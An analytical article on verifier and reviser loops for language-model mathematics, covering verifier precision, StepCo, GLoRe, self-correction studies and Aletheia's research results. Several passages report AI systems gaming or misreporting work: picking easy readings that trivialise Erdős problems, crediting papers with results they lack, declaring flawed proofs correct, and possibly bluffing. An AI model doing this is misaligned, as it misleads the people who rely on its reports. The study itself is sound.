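The verifier's error rates are the same in every row. When half the candidates are correct, 90% of the solutions it accepts are correct, but this falls to a third when only 5% of candidates are correct. To reach 90% precision in that case, it would have to accept only about 0.5% of wrong solutions instead of 10%.

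Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for the two hardest problems they took from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All the proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Its verdicts were therefore 85% accurate, even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Giving it a reference solution or taking the majority of five judgements did not fix this.

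The same arithmetic distorts scores on leaderboards that use a model as the grader. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to score models on 300 theorems from theoretical computer science. The verifier agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 proofs, half of them correct. If such a verifier accepted 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, a model that proved nothing would still score 10%, and a true success rate of 25% would appear as 30%.

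This matters most for the problems people want to use a verifier on. Developers tend to validate it on problems that the generator solves fairly often, because these supply plenty of correct examples. They then run it on harder problems, where $p$ is lower and the errors may be subtler, which would raise $b$. Aletheia's record on open problems, where few candidate solutions are right, is an example.

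### A test procedure

The studies above suggest how to test a verifier before relying on it.

1. Fix the model, the prompt, the threshold and the rule for combining checks. Changing any of them can move precision by tens of points, as the prompt did for Qwen3-30B.
2. Draw a fresh sample of problems that played no part in training or tuning. This is easy to get wrong. Paparas and colleagues call their 100 expert-labelled proofs held out, but their account of the verifier's design describes optimising the prompt on what appears to be the same set.
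3. Match the difficulty of the intended use, and let the generator produce candidates at its natural rate of success. A set that is half correct and half wrong is useful for estimating $a$ and $b$, but its precision will not carry over.
4. Include a generator that the verifier was not trained on. A verifier may have learned one model's style, and it may share blind spots with a generator from the same family. Paparas and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was a poor judge of its own proofs: in 93.4% of the cases where it accepted one, its repeated judgements were unanimous. Another model's criticism separated right from wrong proofs much better. A randomly chosen correct proof got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% to 90% of the time, although the paper's automated grader decided which proofs were correct.
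5. Have experts label the accepted items, which gives precision directly, and a random sample of the rejected ones, which shows what the verifier throws away. They should not know the verdicts. For each rejection, they should also check whether the stated fault exists and is in the right place, as in meta-verification.
6. Where final answers exist, add problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each generator, and include solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The balanced solutions expose a verifier that judges by style, and the lucky ones expose a verifier that only predicts answers.

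The number of expert labels needed depends on the claim. If experts check 59 accepted items and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of acceptances are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 items. At QED's rate of 17 acceptances in 214 candidates, collecting 59 would take about 740 candidate proofs. Ruling out a bad verifier takes far fewer labels. If only 32% of its acceptances are right, an expert who reads three accepted proofs has about a 97% chance of finding a wrong one.

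## Revising a solution from the verifier's report

A verifier that passes such tests identifies faulty solutions, but a reviser still has to repair them. The reviser may repeat the error or introduce another, and if the verifier wrongly flags a correct solution, the reviser may make it incorrect. Whether revision improves accuracy depends on the combined effect of the reviser's and verifier's errors, and on how often the generator's first solution is correct.

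### When, where and how to revise

Havrilla and colleagues split revision into three decisions: whether the draft is wrong, which step went wrong first, and how to rewrite the draft. Their system, GLoRe, uses separate models for these decisions.

An outcome reward model decides when. It is less suited to deciding where, because its score for an unfinished solution is a forecast of the generator's success. If the generator nearly always fails at division, a division problem gets a low score before the generator has written a single step. To locate errors, the team trained a second verifier on hard labels from 8 rollouts per step. These are the results for verifiers built from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on GSM8K:

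| Verifier | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 73% | 85% |
| Verifier trained on rollouts | 81% | 80% |

Each verifier is better at the job it was built for, so GLoRe uses both. The step labels in this test came from the same rollout procedure used to train the second verifier, which gives that verifier an advantage.

### StepCo line by line

StepCo, the system in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*, uses one verifier to decide both when and where. It works as follows:

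1. The generator writes a solution $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with tags around each step.
2. For each step, the verifier reads the question and the solution up to that point, and estimates the step value $p(s_i)$.
3. The system finds the first step whose score is below a threshold $\theta$: $k = \min\{i : p(s_i) < \theta\}$.
4. If there is no such step, it returns the solution.
5. Otherwise, it keeps $s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}$. It shows the generator the whole solution, the position of step $k$ and its score, and asks for a rewrite from step $k$ onwards.
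6. It goes back to the second line, up to $T$ times. After the last rewrite, it returns whatever solution it has.

The team used $\theta = 0.5$ and $T = 5$. From the second round on, the search starts at the step flagged in the previous round, so the system never rechecks the steps it has kept. Here is a run on the faulty pen solution, with invented scores in brackets.

| Round | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | What happens |
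|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 96 (0.90) | 96 − 15 = 71 (0.15) | 71 × 2 = 142 (0.02) | keep step 1, rewrite the rest |
| 2 | 12 × 8 = 96 (kept) | 96 − 15 = 81 (0.95) | 81 × 2 = 162 (0.99) | accept |

StepCo would flag the lucky solution too. The verifier's score for step 2 doesn't depend on later steps, so it is 0.15 whether the final answer is 142 or 162.

A mistake about an error's location is harder to recover from. If the verifier passed step 2 and flagged step 3, the reviser would keep 71 and most likely write 71 × 2 = 142 again. Later searches would start from step 3, so the error at step 2 would probably remain until the rounds ran out.

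The published results date from 2024 and come from models that newer ones have since overtaken. With GPT-4o, StepCo averaged 94.1% on eight sets of mathematics problems, most of them at school level, which was 2.4 points above best-of-10 and took 77.8% fewer tokens. A single round of revision reached 92.3%. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, StepCo averaged 84.7% and best-of-10 averaged 80.1%. StepCo still averaged 83.8% when Math-Shepherd's verifier replaced its own, so most of the gain over best-of-10 didn't depend on the new verifier.

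The team argues that independent samples tend to repeat the same mistake, while flagging the wrong step steers the generator away from it. In one of their examples, the three highest-scoring solutions all went wrong while simplifying the same fraction. But only 21.2% of the best-of-10 failures they examined had no correct solution among the ten. In most of the others, it seems, the verifier ranked a wrong solution above a correct one, so a better verifier might have prevented many of these failures without any revision.

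### Training a reviser on failed and successful attempts

StepCo relies on a model that can revise when prompted. Havrilla and colleagues worked with smaller models and trained them to revise, reusing solutions they had sampled for training the verifiers. Each training example pairs a failed draft with a solution that has the right answer.

Global revision can be trained on any wrong solution paired with any right solution to the same question, but local revision needs pairs that begin with the same steps. To build these, the team takes a failed solution, finds the first step from which every rollout failed, and looks for a successful completion from the step before it. A marker before the wrong step shows the reviser where to start. In the pen problem, the draft would be 96, 71, 142, with the marker before 71. The target would keep 96 and continue with 81 and 162.

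An accidental success can put the marker in the wrong place. Suppose one completion after 96 − 15 = 71 recomputes the difference as 81 and reaches 162. Step 2 would then pass, and the marker would move to step 3. GLoRe guards against this with a check that takes little compute. It counts a completion as a success only if the result of every earlier step reappears in it. The number 71 doesn't reappear in this completion, so GLoRe ignores it. A completion that writes 71 × 2 = 162 would still pass the check, and the reviser could learn from a solution that reached the right answer by luck.

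Two earlier systems resemble this method in part. Self-Correct, by Sean Welleck and colleagues (2022), trained a global reviser on pairs of worse and better outputs, and Havrilla and colleagues name it as their closest precedent. REFINER, by Debjit Paul and colleagues (2023), used hand-crafted alterations to train a model to give feedback on intermediate steps.

### Local and global revision

Local revision keeps the correct steps of a solution, which helps most when the error comes near the end. But it also commits the reviser to the draft's approach. Havrilla and colleagues give the example of a draft that is valid until it requires dividing by a fraction, which the model can't do reliably. A local reviser has to attempt the division again, while a global one can start over with a method that avoids it.

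The table shows the share of wrong drafts that the 13-billion-parameter revisers fixed, on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of school word problems.

| Kind of revision | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| Local, using the verifier trained on rollouts | 28.3% | 23.7% |
| At least one of the two | 41.2% | 37.0% |

On GSM8K, about 15% of the wrong drafts were fixed by both global and local revision, another 13% by global revision alone, and another 13% by local revision alone. Nearly two thirds of the repaired drafts were therefore fixed by only one of the two kinds. This supports the team's view that the two are complementary, but part of the difference may be ordinary variation between attempts. Two global revisions of the same draft would also have fixed somewhat different problems, so the natural comparison would be the overlap between two global revisions.

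On their own, the revisers did little for overall accuracy, because they also rewrote correct drafts. Global revision lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K. GLoRe therefore writes one revision of each kind and uses the outcome reward model to choose among the two revisions and the draft. This raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 65%. Perfect selection would have raised it to about 72%, the original 53% plus 41.2% of the remaining 47%.

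The fair baseline for GLoRe is three independent samples with the same outcome reward model, since this also produces three candidates. GLoRe beat this baseline by around 8 points on GSM8K, but the baseline was much more competitive on SVAMP. Like StepCo's results, these date from 2024, and the models were weak even for that time.

### When revision helps

Five rates determine the gain from one round of revision:

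- $p$, the share of drafts that are correct;
- $t$, the share of wrong drafts that the verifier flags;
- $r$, the share of those that the reviser repairs;
- $f$, the share of correct drafts that the verifier flags by mistake;
- $b$, the share of those that the reviser breaks.

Revision repairs $(1-p)tr$ of all problems and breaks $pfb$, so

$$\text{gain} = (1-p)\,t\,r - p\,f\,b.$$

Suppose $t = 0.8$, $r = 0.5$, $f = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, and take 100 problems with $p = 0.6$. Of the 40 wrong drafts, the verifier flags 32 and the reviser repairs 16. Of the 60 correct drafts, the verifier flags 6 and the reviser breaks 3. Accuracy rises by 13 points, to 73%. The same verifier and reviser do less for a better generator:

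| Correct drafts | Repaired | Broken | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.0% | 1.5% | +26.5 |
| 60% | 16.0% | 3.0% | +13.0 |
| 80% | 8.0% | 4.0% | +4.0 |
| 95% | 2.0% | 4.75% | −2.75 |

The gain is zero when

$$p^* = \frac{tr}{tr + fb} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.05} \approx 0.89,$$

and revision does harm above that point. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would move the break-even point to about 0.98. As generators improve, then, a developer who keeps the same verifier will at some point start to lose accuracy by revising.

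In StepCo's published results on GSM8K with GPT-3.5-Turbo, revision fixed 13.7% of all answers and broke 5.3%. A baseline in which the model reviewed its own work without a verifier fixed 9.5% and broke 14.5%. (The paper calls this baseline Self-Correct, but it is a prompting method, not the trained system by Welleck and colleagues.) GPT-3.5-Turbo started at 78.6% accuracy, so StepCo repaired 64% of wrong answers and broke 7% of right ones. At those rates, its break-even point, the starting accuracy above which revision does more harm than good, is about 90%. The baseline repaired 44% and broke 18%, which puts its break-even point at about 71%. Revision therefore raised accuracy with StepCo and lowered it with the baseline, because the model's starting accuracy was between the two break-even points.

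The break-even point is also the limit for repeated revision. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) split self-correction into two abilities, keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that if both rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges to $p^*$ from any starting point. In the example above, it would rise from 60% to 73%, 80% and 84%, and level off at 89%. The predicted curves closely matched five rounds of measurements on a range of models and tasks, where the models were prompted to revise only by being asked the question again.

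### Revising without outside feedback

A system without a separate verifier would be simpler and cheaper. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by having a model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again. Their results on GSM8K were:

| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
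| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Rewording the review prompt didn't change the conclusion. The team argued that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct, so asking them to find problems mostly led them to change their answers.

Huang and colleagues found three reasons why earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Some had used the known answer to decide when to stop, which sets the false-alarm rate to zero. With that help, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% instead of falling. Others had compared several model calls with one. A debate between copies of a model reached 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In a third case, the review prompt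 contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. When the first prompt included them, the model scored 81.8% on a task of writing text under constraints, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, studied finding errors separately from fixing them. They collected solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five simple tasks such as sorting words, and labelled the first wrong step in each. Where people did the labelling, they agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4's best accuracy at locating the error was 52.9%. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have similar trouble with mathematics, even when given a reference solution.

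Fixing errors went better. Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error, kept the steps before it, and resampled the wrong step up to eight times until it changed, then had the model finish the solution. Depending on the task, this repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random. In simulations with imperfect locations, the gains outweighed the losses on most tasks once about 60% to 70% of the locations were correct.

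Even when given the true location of an error, revision turned some right answers wrong, up to 11% on one task. The procedure revised only solutions that contained an error, so these solutions must have reached the right answer by luck. The team calculated that revision on the task of tracking shuffled objects would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The loss rate used for the second figure comes from three lucky solutions out of 45.

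### What reasoning models change

Reasoning models, common since 2025, learn to work through a problem at length before answering and check some of their work along the way. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight such models did after reaching a first candidate answer in their reasoning. More than 90% of the later passes only confirmed the existing answer, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. These passes used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

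But a count that starts at the first complete answer leaves out errors the model caught earlier. *FoE* (2026) found that 67.1% of the responses to errors within a model's first solution were genuine corrections, while another 32.4% changed the wording but kept the faulty logic. In later solutions within the same scratch reasoning, genuine corrections were no longer the most common response. Reasoning models therefore seem to correct themselves mostly before they settle on an answer, and asking them to review the finished answer adds little.

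*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and got results more favourable to unaided review. In the table below, "fixed" and "broken" are shares of all questions, and the last column is calculated from them with the break-even formula.

| Model and task | First answer correct | Fixed | Broken | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, satisfying a logical formula | 78.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 99% |
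| DeepSeek V3.1, hard reasoning, open answers | 35.3% | 14.1% | 2.4% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard reasoning, open answers | 80.9% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions, multiple choice | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 37% |

The first task asks for true or false values that make a logical formula hold. Finding these values is hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the formula. DeepSeek V3.1 almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one on this task. On expert multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected. Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on tasks that two judge models had rated as easier to verify.

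The blanket claim of 2023 therefore no longer holds, although its explanation still fits, since unaided revision works where the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the 2026 study compares revision only with a single first answer, not with a method that uses equal compute, as Huang and colleagues demanded. A majority vote over the same number of calls might have improved results as much.

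### A score, a location or a written criticism

StepCo gives the reviser the faulty step's location and score, while GLoRe gives only the location. In both cases the reviser has to work out the repair, whereas a written criticism can include it.

In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) tested whether criticism helps more when it is specific to each step. A critic model reads the whole solution, labels every step correct, partly correct or incorrect, and explains or corrects the faulty ones. The generator keeps the steps marked correct and rewrites the others, for up to four rounds. In the comparison method, Reflexion, the same critic reads only the final answer and writes two or three general sentences about it.

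The tests were GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems). On each test, versions of GPT-5.4 or a smaller related model served as both generator and critic, with more reasoning effort for the critic.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 5 samples | 89.9% | 88.9% | 41.7% |
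| Criticism of the final answer | 86.4% | 80.0% | 37.9% |
| Criticism of each step | 94.9% | 90.0% | 50.0% |

Step-level criticism beat criticism of the answer by 8.5 to 12.1 points. Chen attributes this to the level of detail, but only the step-level critic could read the working. A cleaner test would show the working to both critics and restrict only what they write. The figures also come from single runs, and the step-level row gives the best result from four round limits. On GPQA, results across those limits ranged from 87.9% to 94.9%.

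In an example from Chen, a solution to an AIME problem counted a boundary case twice in its fifth step. After general criticism, the generator abandoned a sound strategy and made a new error. The step-level critic confirmed the first four steps, identified the double count and gave the correction, which was to subtract 1. The generator applied it and got the right answer, but the critic had already done the mathematics needed to fix the error.

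### Separating revision from a stronger critic

If the critic is better at mathematics than the generator, revision may improve the solution only because the generator copied from the critic. A developer could then skip the revision and have the critic solve the problem. Chen's study allows revised solutions to be compared with the critic's own for six pairs of different models on science and mathematics.

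| Task | Generator | Critic | Generator alone | Critic alone | After revision, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B | 71.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | 71.5% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| GPQA | Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-5.1 | 79.2% | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| AIME | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B | 11.7% | 89.2% | 70.0% |
| AIME | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | 11.7% | 78.3% | 63.3% |
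| AIME | Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-5.1 | 90.2% | 92.7% | 80.0% |

The critic alone beat the revised generator every time, by 8 to 25 points. With GLM-5.1 as the critic, revision made Nemotron-3-Super worse than it was alone. Including the programming tasks, revision made the generator worse in 5 of the 11 configurations that had a generator baseline.

Another problem with the paper's most striking gain is that the single-attempt score was probably measured under different conditions, so the gain can't be credited to criticism. On AIME, the smallest GPT-5.4 model rose 63 points, from 26.7% alone to 90.0% with step-level criticism from the same model at higher effort. But a majority vote over five of its own samples, without a critic, reached 88.9%. If the model solved only 26.7% of problems per attempt, such a vote should be right on about half of them at most, even if no two wrong answers ever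 matched.

To separate the two effects, a study would need the generator's accuracy without revision at equal compute, its accuracy after revising from its own criticism, its accuracy after revising from the stronger critic's, and the critic's accuracy alone. The second minus the first gives the gain from revision, and the third minus the second gives the gain from consulting a stronger model. Chen's GPQA result for GPT-5.4 comes closest to measuring the gain from revision, because the generator and critic are the same model and the paper lists the same accuracy for both. Accuracy was 2.1 points higher than the generator's alone, a difference of about four questions.

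GLoRe and StepCo are older but give better evidence that revision itself can help. GLoRe built its verifiers and revisers from the same base model as its generator and still beat three independent samples on GSM8K. StepCo used GPT-4o as the reviser and a much weaker model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, as the verifier. The verifier returned only a position and a probability, so GPT-4o had to find the corrections itself.

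## Running the loop and deciding when to stop

A verifier-reviser loop repeatedly checks and revises a solution until a stopping rule ends it. Whoever runs it has to decide how many checks a solution must pass, when to repair a failed solution rather than start again, when to give up, and how much compute to use for generating solutions and how much for checking them. These settings affect accuracy as well as total compute, because a loop that continues until the verifier accepts something gives the verifier many chances to accept a wrong solution.

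### A loop built from prompts

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model for every role, without any training. The pipeline works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for full rigour, or for a partial result if the model can't finish.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason for at most 32,768 tokens per call and almost always used them all in the first step, so this second call gives it room to continue.
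3. Under a verifier prompt, the model checks each step and writes a bug report. A critical error is a false statement or an invalid inference. A justification gap is an incomplete argument for a conclusion that may be true. The prompt forbids the verifier to repair anything.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes faults that don't exist, a simple form of meta-verification.
5. The model revises the solution and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a criticism, the prompt encourages it to make the passage clearer.
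6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times. It rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after many rounds.

The team ran this procedure repeatedly on each problem of IMO 2025. It solved the same five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. MathArena, an outside group that tests models on new contests, had measured scores of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% for the three models when each chose the best of its own 32 solutions. MathArena also ran the pipeline on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code was public. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it.

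These are large gains, but neither comparison holds compute equal. A run takes seven calls if its first solution passes, and each further round adds more. Huang and Yang needed more compute to solve the first two IMO problems without hints than with them. They don't compare the pipeline's total compute with that of 32 samples.

They also didn't measure the verifier's error rate. Their impression from long use is that it seldom misses a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. The five-check rule depends on the claim about repeated runs.

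### Why repeated checks reach a floor

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong solutions. If its mistakes are independent from one check to the next, five checks reduce this to $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. But some errors may be invisible to the verifier, however often it looks. If a share $c$ of wrong solutions always pass and the others pass each check with probability $u$, the share that pass $k$ checks is

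$$F_k = c + (1-c)\,u^k.$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $u = 0.158$, a single check again accepts 20%. The table compares the two cases and also shows how many correct solutions survive, assuming that each passes a check 90% of the time. (All the rates are invented.)

| Checks required | Wrong solutions accepted, independent mistakes | Wrong solutions accepted, 5% always pass | Correct solutions accepted |
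|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 35% |

After three checks, the false-acceptance rate is close to its floor of 5%, and further checks mostly reject correct solutions. A developer can look for the floor by running five more checks on solutions that have already passed five. If almost none of the solutions known to be wrong fail the second set, more checks by the same verifier won't help.

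The floor matters more in a loop because the loop tries again after every rejection. Suppose the generator can't solve a problem, so all of its attempts are wrong. Over ten independent attempts with five checks each, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one wrong solution is 0.3% if its mistakes are independent and 40% if there is a 5% floor. Revision may increase this risk, because the reviser fixes the faults that the verifier reports, so the remaining faults are more likely to be ones the verifier can't detect.

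Adding a second verifier model lowers the floor on undetected errors only if it has different blind spots. If two verifiers each always miss 5% of wrong solutions, 0.25% get past both when their misses are independent, but 5% do when their misses are the same. A jury of other models caught the wrong proof that Moshkov and colleagues' verifiers had accepted unanimously, but at IMO 2026 the jury had the same blind spot as the verifiers.

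### Aletheia's three roles

Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, each with its own prompt and one or more separate calls to a Gemini model. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as running until the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical language, without a formal proof checker.

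The next step depends on the verifier's report. According to *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), Aletheia returns a solution if the verifier finds it correct, sends it to the reviser if it needs minor fixes, and sends it back to the generator for a new attempt if it is critically flawed.

This rule is sensible if the verifier can judge how serious a fault is. Suppose a new attempt has a 10% chance of being correct and takes as much compute as a revision. Revising is worthwhile if the fault is a missing case that a revision would fix half the time, but not if the whole approach is wrong and a revision would succeed only 5% of the time. Huang and Yang's pipeline never solved the sixth IMO problem, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a grid while leaving one square in each row and column uncovered.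 Gemini's attempt relied on the assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile can span both regions, so the rest of the argument failed and a revision could have kept little of it.

The verifier reads the finished solution separately from the generator's scratch reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that with this separation and suitable prompts, the model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest it may have overlooked them because training encouraged it to guess or bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning towards a wrong answer made that answer look better supported than it was. DeepSeek's team had seen a similar problem when its generator declared its own flawed proofs correct in the same response.

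Feng and colleagues don't test which explanation is right. One could give the same verifier each solution with and without the scratch reasoning, and compare how many errors it finds. If the second explanation is right, removing the scratch reasoning should help even when one model plays both roles. But removing it may also make some errors harder to catch, because it sometimes shows that the generator guessed a step.

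Aletheia also searches the web to check sources. Once trained to use search, the model rarely invented papers, but it still credited real papers with results they didn't contain. Access to Python reduced calculation errors only slightly.

### Aletheia's record

Human experts graded all of these results.

| Test | Problems | Answered | Result on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | 30 | 29 | 96% of the available score |
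| FutureMath Basic, PhD-level exercises | Google's internal set | under 60% | over 82% correct |
| Open Erdős problems | 700 | 212 | 63 of 200 gradable answers technically correct, 13 of them as intended |
| FirstProof, run A | 10 | 6 | 4 correct |
| FirstProof, run B | 10 | 6 | 5 correct |

Aletheia scored 93% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, counting the problem it didn't answer. Google had used this benchmark while preparing for IMO 2025, so the problems were not new to the developers. On the harder FutureMath exercises, Aletheia declined to answer far more often, and most of the answers it gave were still right.

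The Erdős problems are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and collected in an online database. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 that the database then listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians judged 12 too ambiguous to grade and found 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 that were technically correct, 50 interpreted the question in a way Erdős hadn't intended, often one that made it trivial.

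For five of the remaining 13, Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature. For another four, it had produced its own solution, but people later found earlier ones. It fully solved two problems that, as far as the team could tell, no one had solved before, and it solved part of two more.

So 31.5% of the gradable answers that passed the verifier were technically correct, and 6.5% answered the intended question. Low precision is expected when few candidates are correct, but the loop also passed many wrong ones. It returned a flawed answer for at least 137 (22%) of the 637 problems for which it didn't return a technically correct one. That rate is for a whole run on each problem, including all attempts and checks. The model was also an early version, and Feng and colleagues describe the one used for the other tests in the table as substantially stronger.

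The 50 misread questions are a different kind of failure from a wrong step. When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer. QED compares the claim with the original problem to catch this kind of failure.

FirstProof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The team ran Aletheia twice, with different Gemini models, and both runs answered the same six problems. Experts judged four of the six answers correct in one run and five in the other. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six correct out of six, although only five of seven experts accepted the one for Problem 8. Somebody had to read both answers to choose the better one.

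Two of the three failures were in run A, which gave a critically flawed proof for Problem 7 and an inadequate one for Problem 8. In run B, Aletheia misinterpreted Problem 5. Sun examined the flawed proof of Problem 7 and found a well-hidden error about multiplicity in one argument, and a second argument that relied on the first. His own verifier, based on GPT-5.4, had difficulty disproving the faulty step. To test whether the verifier could find the error at all, he removed the second argument and stated a background assumption that specialists take for granted. Some errors that one company's verifier misses are apparently hard for another company's model to find too.

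### The comparison on 13 solved problems

To find out what the loop contributes, Feng and colleagues tested Gemini Deep Think on the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered as intended. Deep Think used the same underlying model and explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, but it didn't have Aletheia's separate loop. It solved 8 of the 13, using about twice as much compute per problem as Aletheia.

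The 13 problems were chosen because Aletheia had solved them, so its score of 13 out of 13 was guaranteed and is not clear evidence that the loop is better. If two equally good systems each succeed partly by chance, the one whose successes define the test will appear better.

The two FirstProof runs of Aletheia give a rough idea of how large this effect can be. Run A solved four problems and run B solved five, with three in common. Counting in both directions, the runs reproduced each other's successes in 6 out of 9 cases, or 67%. Deep Think reproduced Aletheia's successes on 8 out of 13 Erdős problems, or 62%. The FirstProof numbers are very small, and the two runs used different models. Even so, Deep Think's 8 out of 13 could arise without any advantage from the loop.

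A fair test would run both systems on a random sample of the 700 problems, or at least run Aletheia again on the 13. The team also compared the systems on prompts from five research papers to which Aletheia or Deep Think had contributed, and the same objection applies there. Deep Think reproduced the contribution for three of the papers with similar total compute.

The two benchmarks are better evidence because nobody chose their problems based on Aletheia's success. Aletheia scored higher than Deep Think at every level of compute tested, with the same underlying model. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, it beat Deep Think's best result by about 3 points, or one problem out of 30. In Luong and Mirrokni's chart for FutureMath Basic, Aletheia scored roughly 46% and Deep Think's best result was about 38%. Each Deep Think result came from a single run per problem, and the team couldn't fix Aletheia's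 compute in advance. The loop probably gives an advantage, but a much smaller one than 13 against 8.

### Splitting compute between generating and checking

The natural alternative to a loop is best-of-N with the same compute budget. Even without revision, there is a tradeoff between generating more attempts and checking them, because both use that budget.

Suppose the budget is 60 units, each attempt uses 5 and each check uses 1. One attempt in ten is correct, and the verifier behaves as in the table above, with 5% of wrong solutions always passing. The system returns the first solution that passes all its checks.

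| Checks per attempt | Attempts | Returns a correct solution | Returns a wrong one | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 5 | 6 | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| up to 5, stopping at the first failure | about 9 | 36% | 27% | 37% |

Going from one check to five removes most of the wrong answers but few correct ones. Going from five to ten lowers the share of returned solutions that are correct from 57% to 44%. Stopping at the first failed check saves most of the compute, because a wrong solution gets only 1.4 checks on average, and the saved compute is enough for about three more attempts.

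Revisions and new attempts use the same compute budget. StepCo used far fewer tokens than best-of-10 on mostly school-level mathematics, but its verifier was a small model and each revision kept part of the draft. For research proofs, a check can take nearly as much compute as an attempt, because the verifier has to work through the argument and look up its sources.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test of whether elaborate systems are worth their cost on such problems. The researchers ran four systems themselves on ten new research problems. At least two expert referees graded each solution as they would a journal submission, without knowing which system had written it. A pass means the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

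| System | Main model | Solutions submitted | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | $1,014 |

The UCLA system passed the same five problems as the model alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil solved two problems that the model alone had failed, including one with a new approach that impressed the referees. Repeated errors in OpenAI's service kept it from submitting anything for a problem that the model alone had solved. Technical faults also corrupted parts of the Momus run.

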